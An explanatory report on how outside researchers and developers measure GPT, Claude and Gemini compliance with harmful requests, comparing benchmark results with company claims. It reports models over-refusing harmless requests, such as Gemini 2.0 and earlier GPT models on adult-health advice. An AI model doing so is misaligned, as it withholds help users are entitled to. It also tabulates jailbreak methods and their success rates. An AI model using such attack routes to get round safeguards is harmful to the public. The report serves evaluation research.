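# Independent tracking of harmful-request compliance across GPT, Claude and Gemini versions

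## How compliance with harmful requests is measured

OpenAI trains its GPT models, Anthropic its Claude models and Google its Gemini models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a weapon. With most major releases, each company publishes a technical report or "system card" that includes results from its own safety tests. These documents mostly describe the newer model as safer. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls the company's 2.0 models "substantially safer" than its 1.5 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all its safety evaluations. The companies also publish some exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

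Universities, research organisations and government institutes have tested the same model families since 2023. Their results can differ greatly from the companies' own, and much of the gap comes from how each side tests.

### One request through a test

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. It has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 topics, including ten plain requests for help with fraud. A tester sends each prompt, along with the chosen settings, to a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed release of a model, such as GPT-4o-2024-05-13. The date matters because a company can replace the model behind a product name without changing the name. Xie and colleagues mostly used no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts in front of a conversation). They set the temperature, which controls how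 much chance enters the choice of words, to 0.7, and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, then decides whether the model's answer counts as compliance. Human reading is the most trusted method but is slow, so Xie and colleagues used a small language model, trained on some human verdicts and checked against others. It labels an answer "fulfillment", their word for compliance, if the answer contains substantial content that directly helps with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology or a remark about ethics. Otherwise it labels the answer a refusal, even if the answer opens with "Sure".

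The same steps follow for the other 439 prompts. If $k$ of the $n$ answers count as compliance, then

$$p = \frac{k}{n}$$

is the compliance rate: the share of harmful requests to which the model gives substantial help. (SORRY-Bench calls it the fulfillment rate.) The refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, is $1-p$ as long as the judge sorts every answer into one class or the other. A judge with a middle verdict for partial help breaks that link.

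GPT-4o complied with 30% of the prompts on this benchmark, or roughly 132 of 440. This rate is an average over 44 topics, so it depends heavily on which topics the benchmark includes. They include legal advice, which most models give freely, as well as harassment and crimes against children, which most models refuse nearly every time. GPT-4o's compliance rate on a single topic, such as weapons, could therefore differ from 30%.

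The measured compliance rate also depends on easily missed details of the test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, another benchmark, found that the permitted length of the answer could by itself change the rate by up to 30% under the word-matching scores that earlier papers used. Procedures can also differ between runs of the same benchmark. Stanford AIMS ran the 100 blunt requests in *SimpleSafetyTests* without a system prompt, whereas the original study ran each model under two.

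Errors by the judge distort results most when compliance is rare. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in a hundred as help, a model that never helps anyone will score 1%, which may be as large as the difference between two versions. In practice, Google's staff read the answers behind Gemini 2.5's losses on automated safety tests and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. When OpenAI (2025) ran its own jailbreak tests on Anthropic's models, Claude matched OpenAI's o3 in one scenario only after the automated grader's mistakes were taken into account.

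### When is a difference between two versions real?

A different set of 440 prompts, drawn in the same way, would have given a somewhat different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts, which lets ordinary survey statistics apply. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for one rate. For the difference between two versions with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

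$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If the versions really had equal rates, a gap wider than 1.96 standard errors would turn up about one time in twenty.

With 440 prompts each, versions that comply at 35% and 30% have a standard error of about 3.2 points on the difference. The gap would have to exceed 6.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so a five-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Comparing low rates also takes many prompts. In its card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, against 97.27% for Opus 4. If the remaining responses are counted as compliance, the rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. By the same standard-error formula, establishing that difference would take about 670 prompts per version, and the formula is less accurate when only a handful of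 responses comply.

Fortunately there is a cheaper remedy than more prompts. When both versions answer the same prompts, a paired test looks at the difference in verdict prompt by prompt, so that the difficulty of the prompts largely cancels out. Miller gives the paired standard error as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores. At $r=0.5$, a value Miller uses for illustration, the bar in the 35%-against-30% example drops from 6.2 points to about 4.4, and the five-point gap passes.

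Collecting several answers to each prompt also makes comparisons more reliable, because the same model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding benchmark with 164 questions on which a model scores 50%. To tell two models apart, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points, a paired one needs 8, and a paired one that also averages many answers to each question needs only 2 to 4. These figures shouldn't be applied unchanged to refusals, but the same logic holds.

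Rewording a prompt adds less statistical information than the number of prompts suggests. Xie and colleagues wrote 20 variants of each of their 440 prompts, which makes 8,800 more prompts but still only 440 underlying requests. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

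These calculations can't correct for a badly chosen set of prompts. The standard error reflects random variation in which prompts were sampled, not how closely they resemble what people with bad intentions type.

### Direct requests, attacks and over-refusal

A direct request states the harmful request plainly, with no attempt to get around the model's training or filters. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Testers who use jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack method. This rate is also $k/n$, and for direct requests it equals the compliance rate.

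A model may refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when someone keeps trying. OpenAI therefore scores some of its tests by the worst of $n$ attempts, so the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt had the same independent chance $q$ of success, an attacker would succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, and a 1% chance per attempt would become 63% over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and some requests may never work. Still, a 99% refusal rate on single attempts is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

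A model can get a low compliance rate by refusing every request, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, which means declining requests that are safe to answer. The hard cases are often dual-use requests, which a legitimate professional and a malicious user might both make, such as a question about a software flaw.

Compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones trade off in practice. Google conceded that its "substantially safer" Gemini 2.0 models over-refused a wide variety of harmless requests. It trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less, and noted that this willingness to engage could affect the automated safety scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model being more cautious about all requests in that area, which the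 compliance score alone would not show. OpenAI claims that Astra improved on both measures, which would be a stronger result if outsiders can reproduce it.

### The model and the product

Outside researchers commonly test a model through its API, the interface through which a program sends prompts and receives answers. Consumers instead use a product, whose safeguards are the model's trained refusals and any filters, monitoring or account controls around it. An API test may cover only some of these safeguards.

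Anthropic's card of September 2026 gives two examples of the same model handling harmful requests differently depending on how it is deployed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable blocks biology and cybersecurity tasks that Mythos permits for vetted users. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the same model's handling of harmful requests. OpenAI also routes some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one the user selected (OpenAI, 2025).

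OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it may restrict or block API users whose biology or chemistry activity looks suspicious, and a researcher who sends many weapons prompts could presumably trigger the same control. Still, a test of the bare model probably overstates how much harmful help an ordinary user of the product would get. Such a test is a good way to detect changes in training between versions, but a poor measure of how well the company protects the public.

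### How developers produce their own figures

Developers mostly measure compliance against their own rules. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of results, describes an automated grader that checks whether answers break OpenAI's policy and whether the model complies with harmless prompts. Google's main safety tests measure how closely Gemini follows Google's content policies. If a company decides to permit a topic, it can stop counting answers on it as failures, while an outside benchmark with a fixed list of topics will show a rise in compliance.

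Hard prompts are useful for finding faults but are a poor basis for comparing versions. OpenAI built the main test set in the Astra card around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Suppose two versions each comply with 5% of all harmful requests, but which requests one complies with is unrelated to which the other does. On a test made only of the old version's failures, the old version will have a compliance rate of 100% and the new one about 5%, though neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, calling the older models' lower refusal rates "expected". Half the prompts in those tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. That guards against a model that has only learned the test, but the prompts are still selected against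 older models.

Test sets also change between releases, usually because they become saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the limit for the test to distinguish them. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called Anthropic's harmful-request test saturated once the score reached 99.78%. Anthropic added harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI introduced its current test set because the older one had become relatively saturated. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. It also notes that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so the baseline for comparison can change too.

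Adding a single topic to a test can noticeably change a model's overall score. hugobowne's *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% for that model and 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from a newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, in which Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time.

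Sometimes the published result is only a comparison with the previous model. In the summary of its Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the model as performing "comparably" to Opus 4.8. Such statements can indicate the direction of a change but don't give a compliance rate, so even a series of them over several releases can't be used to measure a decline.

Internal tests can be partly independent of the people who train the model. The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), separates development evaluations, which help to improve the model, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team runs on data that the developers do not see. The company still employs both groups and decides what to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* raised this objection when OpenAI opened its hub.

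### What "independent" can mean

Tests are most independent when the developer has no role and researchers write the prompts, choose the judge and use access that anyone can buy. SORRY-Bench comes close to this. Its researchers worked at universities, though one acknowledged a research award from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Developers can also influence a test through its definition of harm. Mazeika and colleagues started their list of harmful behaviours from a summary of four companies' usage policies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

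Other outside testers rely on a developer for money, early access or technical help. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models and, when needed, records of the models' reasoning. Such access allows tests that outsiders could not otherwise run, but it also gives the developer a say in what gets tested.

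Government bodies work under such agreements. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries. This did not prevent an unwelcome result, since the institute found a universal jailbreak, but the finding is based on queries that OpenAI chose.

Rival laboratories have the expertise, and perhaps the motive, to find faults in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists support for human misuse among the behaviours Anthropic tested. OpenAI disclaimed any exact comparison, partly because each company knows its own models better. Some of OpenAI's prompts had come from people probing its own models, which favoured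 Claude, and OpenAI thought it unsurprising that Claude did well on them.

These outside tests can be compared with developers' reports on the direction of change from one version to the next, the size of that change, and the ranking of models. A modest test can check the direction if it gives both versions the same prompts and the change is large enough. The size is much harder to compare, because hard and easy prompt sets will give different sizes for the same pair of models. Comparing rankings requires testing every model with the same prompts, judge and settings, a condition that companies' separate reports do not meet.

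## The first version comparisons, 2023 to early 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It said that on its internal evaluations the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its predecessor in ChatGPT, to respond to requests for disallowed content. Four months later, Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses.

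Both figures are ratios, so neither gives a compliance rate. An 82% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. Anthropic's "2x better" is also ambiguous. It presumably means that harmful answers halved, because Claude 2 could not have given twice as many harmless answers if Claude 1.3 already gave them more than half the time. Anthropic based the figure on a large internal set of harmful prompts, which it described as representative, and used automated scoring with regular manual checks.

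The companies qualified these claims at the time. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, calls the model's results on staying within its guardrails the company's best so far, "though far from perfect". The *GPT-4 System Card* describes the safeguards as limited and sometimes brittle, and Anthropic wrote that no model is immune from jailbreaks. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gives the 82% figure without mentioning that it came from internal evaluations.

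### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

In an early outside test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two main versions of each model that OpenAI then offered through its API. They compiled 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. They left the system prompt at its default, set the temperature to 0.1 and labelled every answer by hand. Their "response rate", the share of questions a model answered directly, is in effect a compliance rate.

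They then repeated the test with each question wrapped in a jailbreak, a role-play prompt that had the most user votes in a large public collection.

| Snapshot | Plain question | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

The 16-point fall for GPT-4 on plain questions is well beyond chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. The rise for GPT-3.5, from two answers to eight, is much less certain. By the usual formula, it is almost exactly at the threshold for significance. An exact test, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about a 10% chance of a gap at least this wide if the two snapshots were really equal. A paired test might show whether the rise is real, and Chen and colleagues published all the responses needed to run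 one.

The March figures also seem to conflict with OpenAI's launch claim that GPT-4 was far less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to harmful requests. GPT-4 answered about ten times as many plain questions as GPT-3.5. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI used different prompts and its GPT-3.5 baseline may not have been the March snapshot. The ranking reversed when the jailbreak was used, with GPT-4 answering 78% of the questions and GPT-3.5 answering 100%.

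Chen and colleagues guessed from GPT-4's behaviour that OpenAI had probably given it a stronger safety layer in June. They also asked 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, and GPT-4's response rate on those fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, while GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all of them. Most poll questions are presumably safe to answer, though whether a model should offer opinions at all is debatable. GPT-4 could therefore have answered fewer sensitive questions partly because it had become more reluctant to answer in general, rather than better at recognising harm.

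GPT-4's answers to sensitive questions also shrank, from an average of more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the model stopped explaining its refusals.

GPT-4's improvement on the jailbreak, from 78% to 31%, is large but concerns a single well-known prompt. OpenAI could easily have seen that prompt and trained against it, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the June snapshot would have handled a new jailbreak.

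### How HarmBench works

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, a much larger test, in February 2024. They built it mainly to compare attack methods, because earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups whose results could not be compared. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, including several successive OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the results can also be used to compare versions. Stanford researchers later reran the benchmark on newer models, and the UK AI Security Institute has used questions from it.

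The basic unit is a "behaviour", a specific harmful thing for a model to do. Of the 510 behaviours, 110 involve images and 400 are text only. The text behaviours include 200 standard ones, which are short requests that need no further material. Another 100 are contextual, pairing background text, such as a profile of a fictional person, with a request for something harmful based on it. The last 100 are copyright behaviours, which are requests to reproduce protected books or song lyrics.

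Mazeika and colleagues tried to change or drop any dual-use requests in HarmBench. They also wanted it to include some requests for which a model would be more helpful than a search engine. To check this, one of them searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of two older benchmarks and 20 of HarmBench's contextual requests. The searches succeeded for about half of the requests from the older benchmarks and for none of the contextual ones.

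In a test, an attack method first turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. For a direct request, the prompt is the text of the behaviour. The model then answers in up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token to avoid randomness. Finally, a classifier decides which answers count as successes for the attacker.

HarmBench counts an answer as compliance if the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to. Code with errors counts, and so does an answer surrounded by warnings. Vague or very short answers do not count, nor do answers that only discuss the request. The rule is meant to separate willingness from skill. Without it, a weak model would look safe because its help was useless, and a more capable successor would look worse even if it refused just as often. This makes the rule well suited to comparing versions, but it also makes a HarmBench rate a poor guide to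 how much damage the answers could do.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the classifier from Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, over 15 rounds. In each round they collected 10,000 to 15,000 answers from various models and had GPT-4 label them. They added the cases on which the classifier disagreed with GPT-4 to its training data, then retrained it from the original Llama model. The final version agreed with human verdicts on 93% of a separate set of about 600 answers, compared with 88% for GPT-4 with a prompt from an earlier paper and 70% for a method that looks for stock refusal phrases. On answers that open with a refusal and then help anyway, the phrase method was right only 45% of the time, compared with 96% for the new classifier.

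The judge is an open model, so no company can change it without warning. Its training labels came from GPT-4 0613, which is also one of the models under test, so the judge may favour that model's answers. The check against human verdicts limits how much any such bias could matter.

Copyright behaviours have a stricter rule because an attempt to copy a text is hard to distinguish from a harmless imitation. An answer counts only if it contains the protected text, which Mazeika and colleagues detect by comparing digital fingerprints of overlapping passages. If a model attempts to recite a song but gets the words wrong, the answer does not count. The copyright rate therefore depends on how much text a model has memorised as well as on how often it refuses.

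### Direct requests, version by version

The numbers in OpenAI's snapshot names are dates: 0613 is 13 June 2023 and 1106 is 6 November 2023. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March snapshots because OpenAI had not guaranteed to keep them available beyond June 2024. Gemini Pro belonged to the first generation of Gemini models, so it has no predecessor in the table. These are the compliance rates for direct requests on the test behaviours:

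| Model | All text behaviours | Standard | Contextual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 22.2% | 16.4% | 45.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 33.8% | 36.5% | 61.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 0613 | 20.9% | 10.7% | 51.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 9.7% | 6.9% | 21.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 1 | 5.6% | 1.9% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude 2 | 1.9% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.9% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
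| Gemini Pro | 19.4% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The newer GPT-3.5 complied more than the older one, while GPT-4 and Claude moved the other way. Whether these changes are larger than chance depends on the number of prompts. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 80 of the 400 text behaviours for people who are developing attacks or defences, which leaves 320 for the test. The percentages fit that number (and suggest 159 standard, 81 contextual and 80 copyright behaviours). GPT-3.5 therefore complied with 71 requests in June and 108 in November, and the standard error of the difference is

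$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.222\times0.778}{320}+\frac{0.338\times0.662}{320}}\approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. The rise of 11.6 points is 3.3 times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The same calculation for GPT-4, which went from 67 answers to 31, gives a fall of four standard errors.

Claude 1 complied with 18 requests and Claude 2 with six. The compliance rate fell by about 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. At 2.5 standard errors, the fall is statistically significant by the usual test, although with counts this small a few different verdicts would change the result. Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 have identical rates in every column, but with only six compliant answers each, the test has little ability to detect a difference between them.

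The 80 behaviours outside the test set allow a rough check. On these, GPT-3.5's compliance rose from 17.5% to 30.0% and GPT-4's fell from 21.3% to 7.5%, similar to the changes in the main test. But each of the three Claude versions complied with two requests (2.5%). This doesn't contradict the fall for Claude in the main test, because 80 prompts are too few to reveal a change of that size, but it does leave the evidence for Claude much weaker than the evidence for the GPT models.

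The APIs for Claude and Gemini included filters that testers could not turn off, while OpenAI's had none that Mazeika and colleagues knew of. Claude's rates therefore reflect the model and the filter together, and the improvement between versions could have come from either. For the same reason, the table does not fairly rank how well the three companies trained their models to refuse.

### Setting the results beside the developers' claims

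Anthropic's claim of a twofold improvement holds up fairly well. The number of answers fell from 18 to six, a threefold improvement, though with such small counts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 7.5-fold. The comparison is not exact, because Mazeika and colleagues list the older model only as Claude 1, which may not be the 1.3 version that Anthropic used.

The results give less support to OpenAI's claim of an 82% reduction. Between the two June snapshots, GPT-4 complied only 6% less often than GPT-3.5, with 67 answers against 71. The reduction was 35% on standard behaviours, which are probably closest to the blunt requests in a typical refusal test, but GPT-4 complied slightly more often than GPT-3.5 on contextual ones. By November the gap had widened to 71%, though about half of the widening came from GPT-3.5 complying more often. These results don't disprove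 the 82% figure, which concerned the March launch and OpenAI's own prompts, but they suggest that a reader in 2023 would have been wrong to expect an improvement of that size on harmful requests written by others.

In both outside studies, GPT-4 became less compliant and GPT-3.5 became more compliant, although the evidence for GPT-3.5's earlier rise is weak. The compliance rates differ greatly between the studies. The June snapshot of GPT-4 answered 5% of Chen and colleagues' questions and complied with 20.9% of HarmBench's requests.

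### Why the type of request matters

Much of that 20.9% comes from contextual behaviours. GPT-4 0613 complied with more than half of these, compared with about a tenth of the standard ones. This may be because a contextual request looks like ordinary work on a supplied document. Developers may also have trained on prompts similar to the standard behaviours, which Mazeika and colleagues modelled on existing datasets. The models complied most often with requests where a search engine would have been least useful. Averaged over the attacks, the GPT models did worst on the topic of misinformation.

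Contextual behaviours also account for most of the improvement between versions. GPT-4 Turbo gave 36 fewer answers overall and 25 fewer on contextual behaviours. On standard behaviours, its answers fell only from 17 to 11, which could easily be chance. Claude gave 12 fewer answers on contextual behaviours, the same as its overall drop, because it also gave three fewer on standard behaviours and three more on copyright ones. A benchmark of only blunt, self-contained requests would have shown little change in either family.

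Copyright behaviours shift some of the totals in the opposite direction. The November GPT-3.5 reproduced no protected text, down from eight cases in June, while its compliance with standard behaviours more than doubled. Without the copyright behaviours, its compliance rate rose from 26% to 45%, a much larger increase than in its overall rate. Gemini Pro had the highest copyright rate of the eight models, with 19 of its 62 compliant answers involving copyright. Excluding copyright behaviours would lower its overall rate to about 18% and raise that of GPT-4 0613 to about 25%.

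### Results under attack

A tester who used only jailbreaks would have reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-3.5. The table shows success rates for several classes of attack on the same test behaviours.

| Class of attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0613 to 1106 | GPT-4 0613 to GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | Claude 1 to Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 22.2% → 33.8% | 20.9% → 9.7% | 5.6% → 1.9% |
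| Human-written jailbreaks | 24.7% → 3.1% | 12.1% → 2.6% | 2.8% → 0.2% |
| Persuasive rewording | 15.2% → 11.3% | 17.0% → 11.6% | 1.4% → 1.1% |
| Attacker model refining its prompts over several rounds | 47.8% → 36.3% | 39.4% → 33.8% | 10.9% → 4.1% |
| Text optimised against open models | 38.6% → 42.6% | 22.5% → 22.3% | 12.5% → 3.0% |
| Prompts developed against GPT-4 and reused | 63.0% → 47.6% | 55.8% → 57.7% | 1.6% → 0.6% |

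The success rate of human-written jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 fell from 24.7% to 3.1% over five months, while the model's compliance with direct requests rose by half. The November snapshot was about eleven times less likely to comply with a harmful request when one of these jailbreaks was added. The most natural explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse prompts that resemble jailbreaks circulating online, and that this training did not reduce compliance with direct requests. HarmBench's results cannot confirm this because they include only the models' answers.

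The 3.1% is also an average over a fixed collection of jailbreaks. A real attacker would keep the ones that worked and drop the rest, so they would probably succeed more often than that.

GPT-4 Turbo has a smaller version of the same problem. It complied with fewer than half as many direct requests as GPT-4 0613, but prompts that Mazeika and colleagues had developed against GPT-4 worked about equally well on both, though their success rate on standard behaviours rose from 67.3% to 81.8%. Only Claude improved in every row, and its filter was again in place.

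### Does a larger model refuse more?

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between model size and resistance to attack within six model families. They tested models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters under four attack methods. Earlier research had suggested that larger models are harder to attack, which would offer a simple explanation for improvements between versions.

The direct-request results are similarly mixed. Koala, an open model, complied with 38.1% of requests at 7 billion parameters and 27.2% at 13 billion. In Orca 2, another open family, the smaller model complied with 38.8% and the larger with 45.0%. Differences between families were often much greater. Meta's Llama 2 complied with 3.1% at 70 billion parameters, while Alibaba's Qwen complied with 17.2% at 72 billion.

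Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and methods matter far more than model size. They noted an exception for copyright behaviours, on which the largest models did worse, probably because smaller models cannot reproduce the texts.

The size comparison used only open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published the sizes of the models in the tables above. It is therefore a reason to doubt that scale alone made GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 2 more likely to refuse, but it does not rule out that scale contributed.

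## SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench and changing refusal policies in 2024

In 2024 the developers wanted fewer unnecessary refusals from their models. In March, Anthropic claimed that its new Claude 3 models over-refused less than earlier Claude models. In May, OpenAI published the Model Spec, whose rules for its models' behavior included being as helpful as possible "without overstepping". Google's guidelines for Gemini, as Cui, Chiang and colleagues quote them in *OR-Bench* (2025), allowed a refusal only when no response could meet the user's goals without breaking company policy.

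Two academic benchmarks help show whether a change in compliance reflects a new policy on a topic or a general change in caution. SORRY-Bench covers many topics equally, so a reader can see where compliance changed. OR-Bench pairs harmful prompts with safe ones that look harmful.

### How SORRY-Bench works

Xie and colleagues began with ten older datasets containing more than 3,600 harmful prompts in total. Some topics, such as fraud and sexual content, appeared about three times as often as self-harm, so an overall rate on these datasets would be a poor measure of how models handle self-harm prompts. They used GPT-4 to sort the prompts by topic, manually reviewed those that didn't fit any topic, and ended up with 44 topics. They then selected or wrote ten prompts for each. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to older ones, which makes it less likely that developers had already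 trained models on the benchmark's prompts.

The topics fall into four domains. Five concern hate speech and 19 concern crimes or civil wrongs. Another 15 are "potentially inappropriate", such as adult content and the promotion of political beliefs, and the last five cover advice that normally comes from a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. Companies disagree about many topics in the last two domains, which contain 200 of the 440 prompts. A model that refused every prompt about hate speech and crime but answered the rest would have a compliance rate of 45%.

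Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on the original prompts. They also tested eight of these models on the 20 rewordings of each prompt, which cover six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages other than English.

### Results by version

| Model | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 and 2.1 | under 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 27% |
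| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 16% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 30% |

Gemini's fall is about ten standard errors, so chance can't explain it. GPT-3.5's fall between June and November is about six. Its later rise from 11% to 16% is just over two, and test settings could also contribute to a change that small. When Xie and colleagues reran six open models with randomness turned off, the rates changed by −3 to +5 points.

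GPT-4o complied more often than any earlier GPT-4 version in the test. Xie and colleagues admitted that this looks odd, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes much more safety work than the company did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the other extreme, Claude 2.1 refused all 240 prompts about hate speech and crime.

### When rising compliance follows published policy

Claude and Gemini models refused nearly all of the ten requests for advice on adult content. Most earlier GPT models also refused most of them, but GPT-4o answered most. The Model Spec allows discussion of sex in scientific or medical contexts, so the earlier GPT models were over-refusing by OpenAI's rules.

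GPT-4o also refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content, which the Spec does not allow. If OpenAI had just made the model less careful, compliance would probably have risen on both topics. The difference is good evidence that OpenAI changed its policy on purpose, although Xie and colleagues inferred this from the published rules and the model's answers, without seeing how it was trained. On the topic where compliance rose, the higher rate is a safety failure only if one thinks the policy itself is unsafe.

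The same defence is weaker for some of the other topics. GPT-4o complied with about 84 more prompts than the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Advice on adult content accounts for at most ten of these and professional advice for at most 50, so at least 24 or so came from other topics. Xie and colleagues point to higher compliance on political beliefs, social stereotypes and extremist content, which they link to a rule that the model should not try to change anyone's mind. One example in the Spec has the model comply with a request to argue in favour of violent extremists.

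A published rule shows that OpenAI intended such answers, but it doesn't make them less useful to someone who wants propaganda. Whether the increase counts as a failure depends on whether one accepts the rule. Xie and colleagues caution that a lower rate on their benchmark does not necessarily mean a safer model.

### Rewording the requests

GPT-4o complied with more of the original English prompts than the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, but with fewer in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi. In those languages, GPT-3.5's rate rose to between 36% and 38%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 26% and 31%. The newer model was therefore more consistent across languages, an improvement that an English-only test would not show.

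Persuasive rewordings greatly increased compliance in both models, to 53–80% for GPT-3.5 and 82–95% for GPT-4o. Each model's compliance rate on the original prompts is therefore a poor guide to how it responds when someone gives a reason for asking.

Encoded prompts usually had the opposite effect, because most models could not decode them and replied with nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o complied more often than usual under two of the four encodings, possibly because it was better at decoding them. A more capable model can therefore look less safe because it can decode more of the test prompts.

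### How much the judge matters

To choose a judge, six members of Xie's team labelled 7,040 answers by hand, which took about 50 hours in total. For each prompt, they labelled eight answers to the original wording and eight to rewordings. They used 2,640 of the labels to train candidate judges and the other 4,400 to test them.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

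$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the human agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Correcting for chance matters because about 70% of the answers were refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would be right about 70% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

The table gives kappa multiplied by 100, along with the share of refusals and of compliant answers that each judge labelled correctly.

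| Judge | Kappa | Refusals | Compliant answers | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 83.8 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 112 s |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 81.0 | 91.1% | 93.4% | 11 s |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 78.9 | 96.5% | 79.6% | 260 s |
| HarmBench classifier | 52.5 | 97.2% | 48.5% | 16 s |
| Search for refusal phrases | 37.4 | 74.5% | 65.9% | about 0 s |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on the human verdicts. Xie and colleagues chose the fine-tuned Mistral, a small open model, because it was nearly as accurate as the best judge and took a tenth of the time.

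The HarmBench classifier missed more than half of the compliant answers. To see how this affects a compliance rate, suppose that a model truly complies with a share $p$ of requests, and that a judge correctly labels a share $s$ of compliant answers and a share $f$ of refusals. The measured rate is then

$$m = sp + (1-f)(1-p)$$

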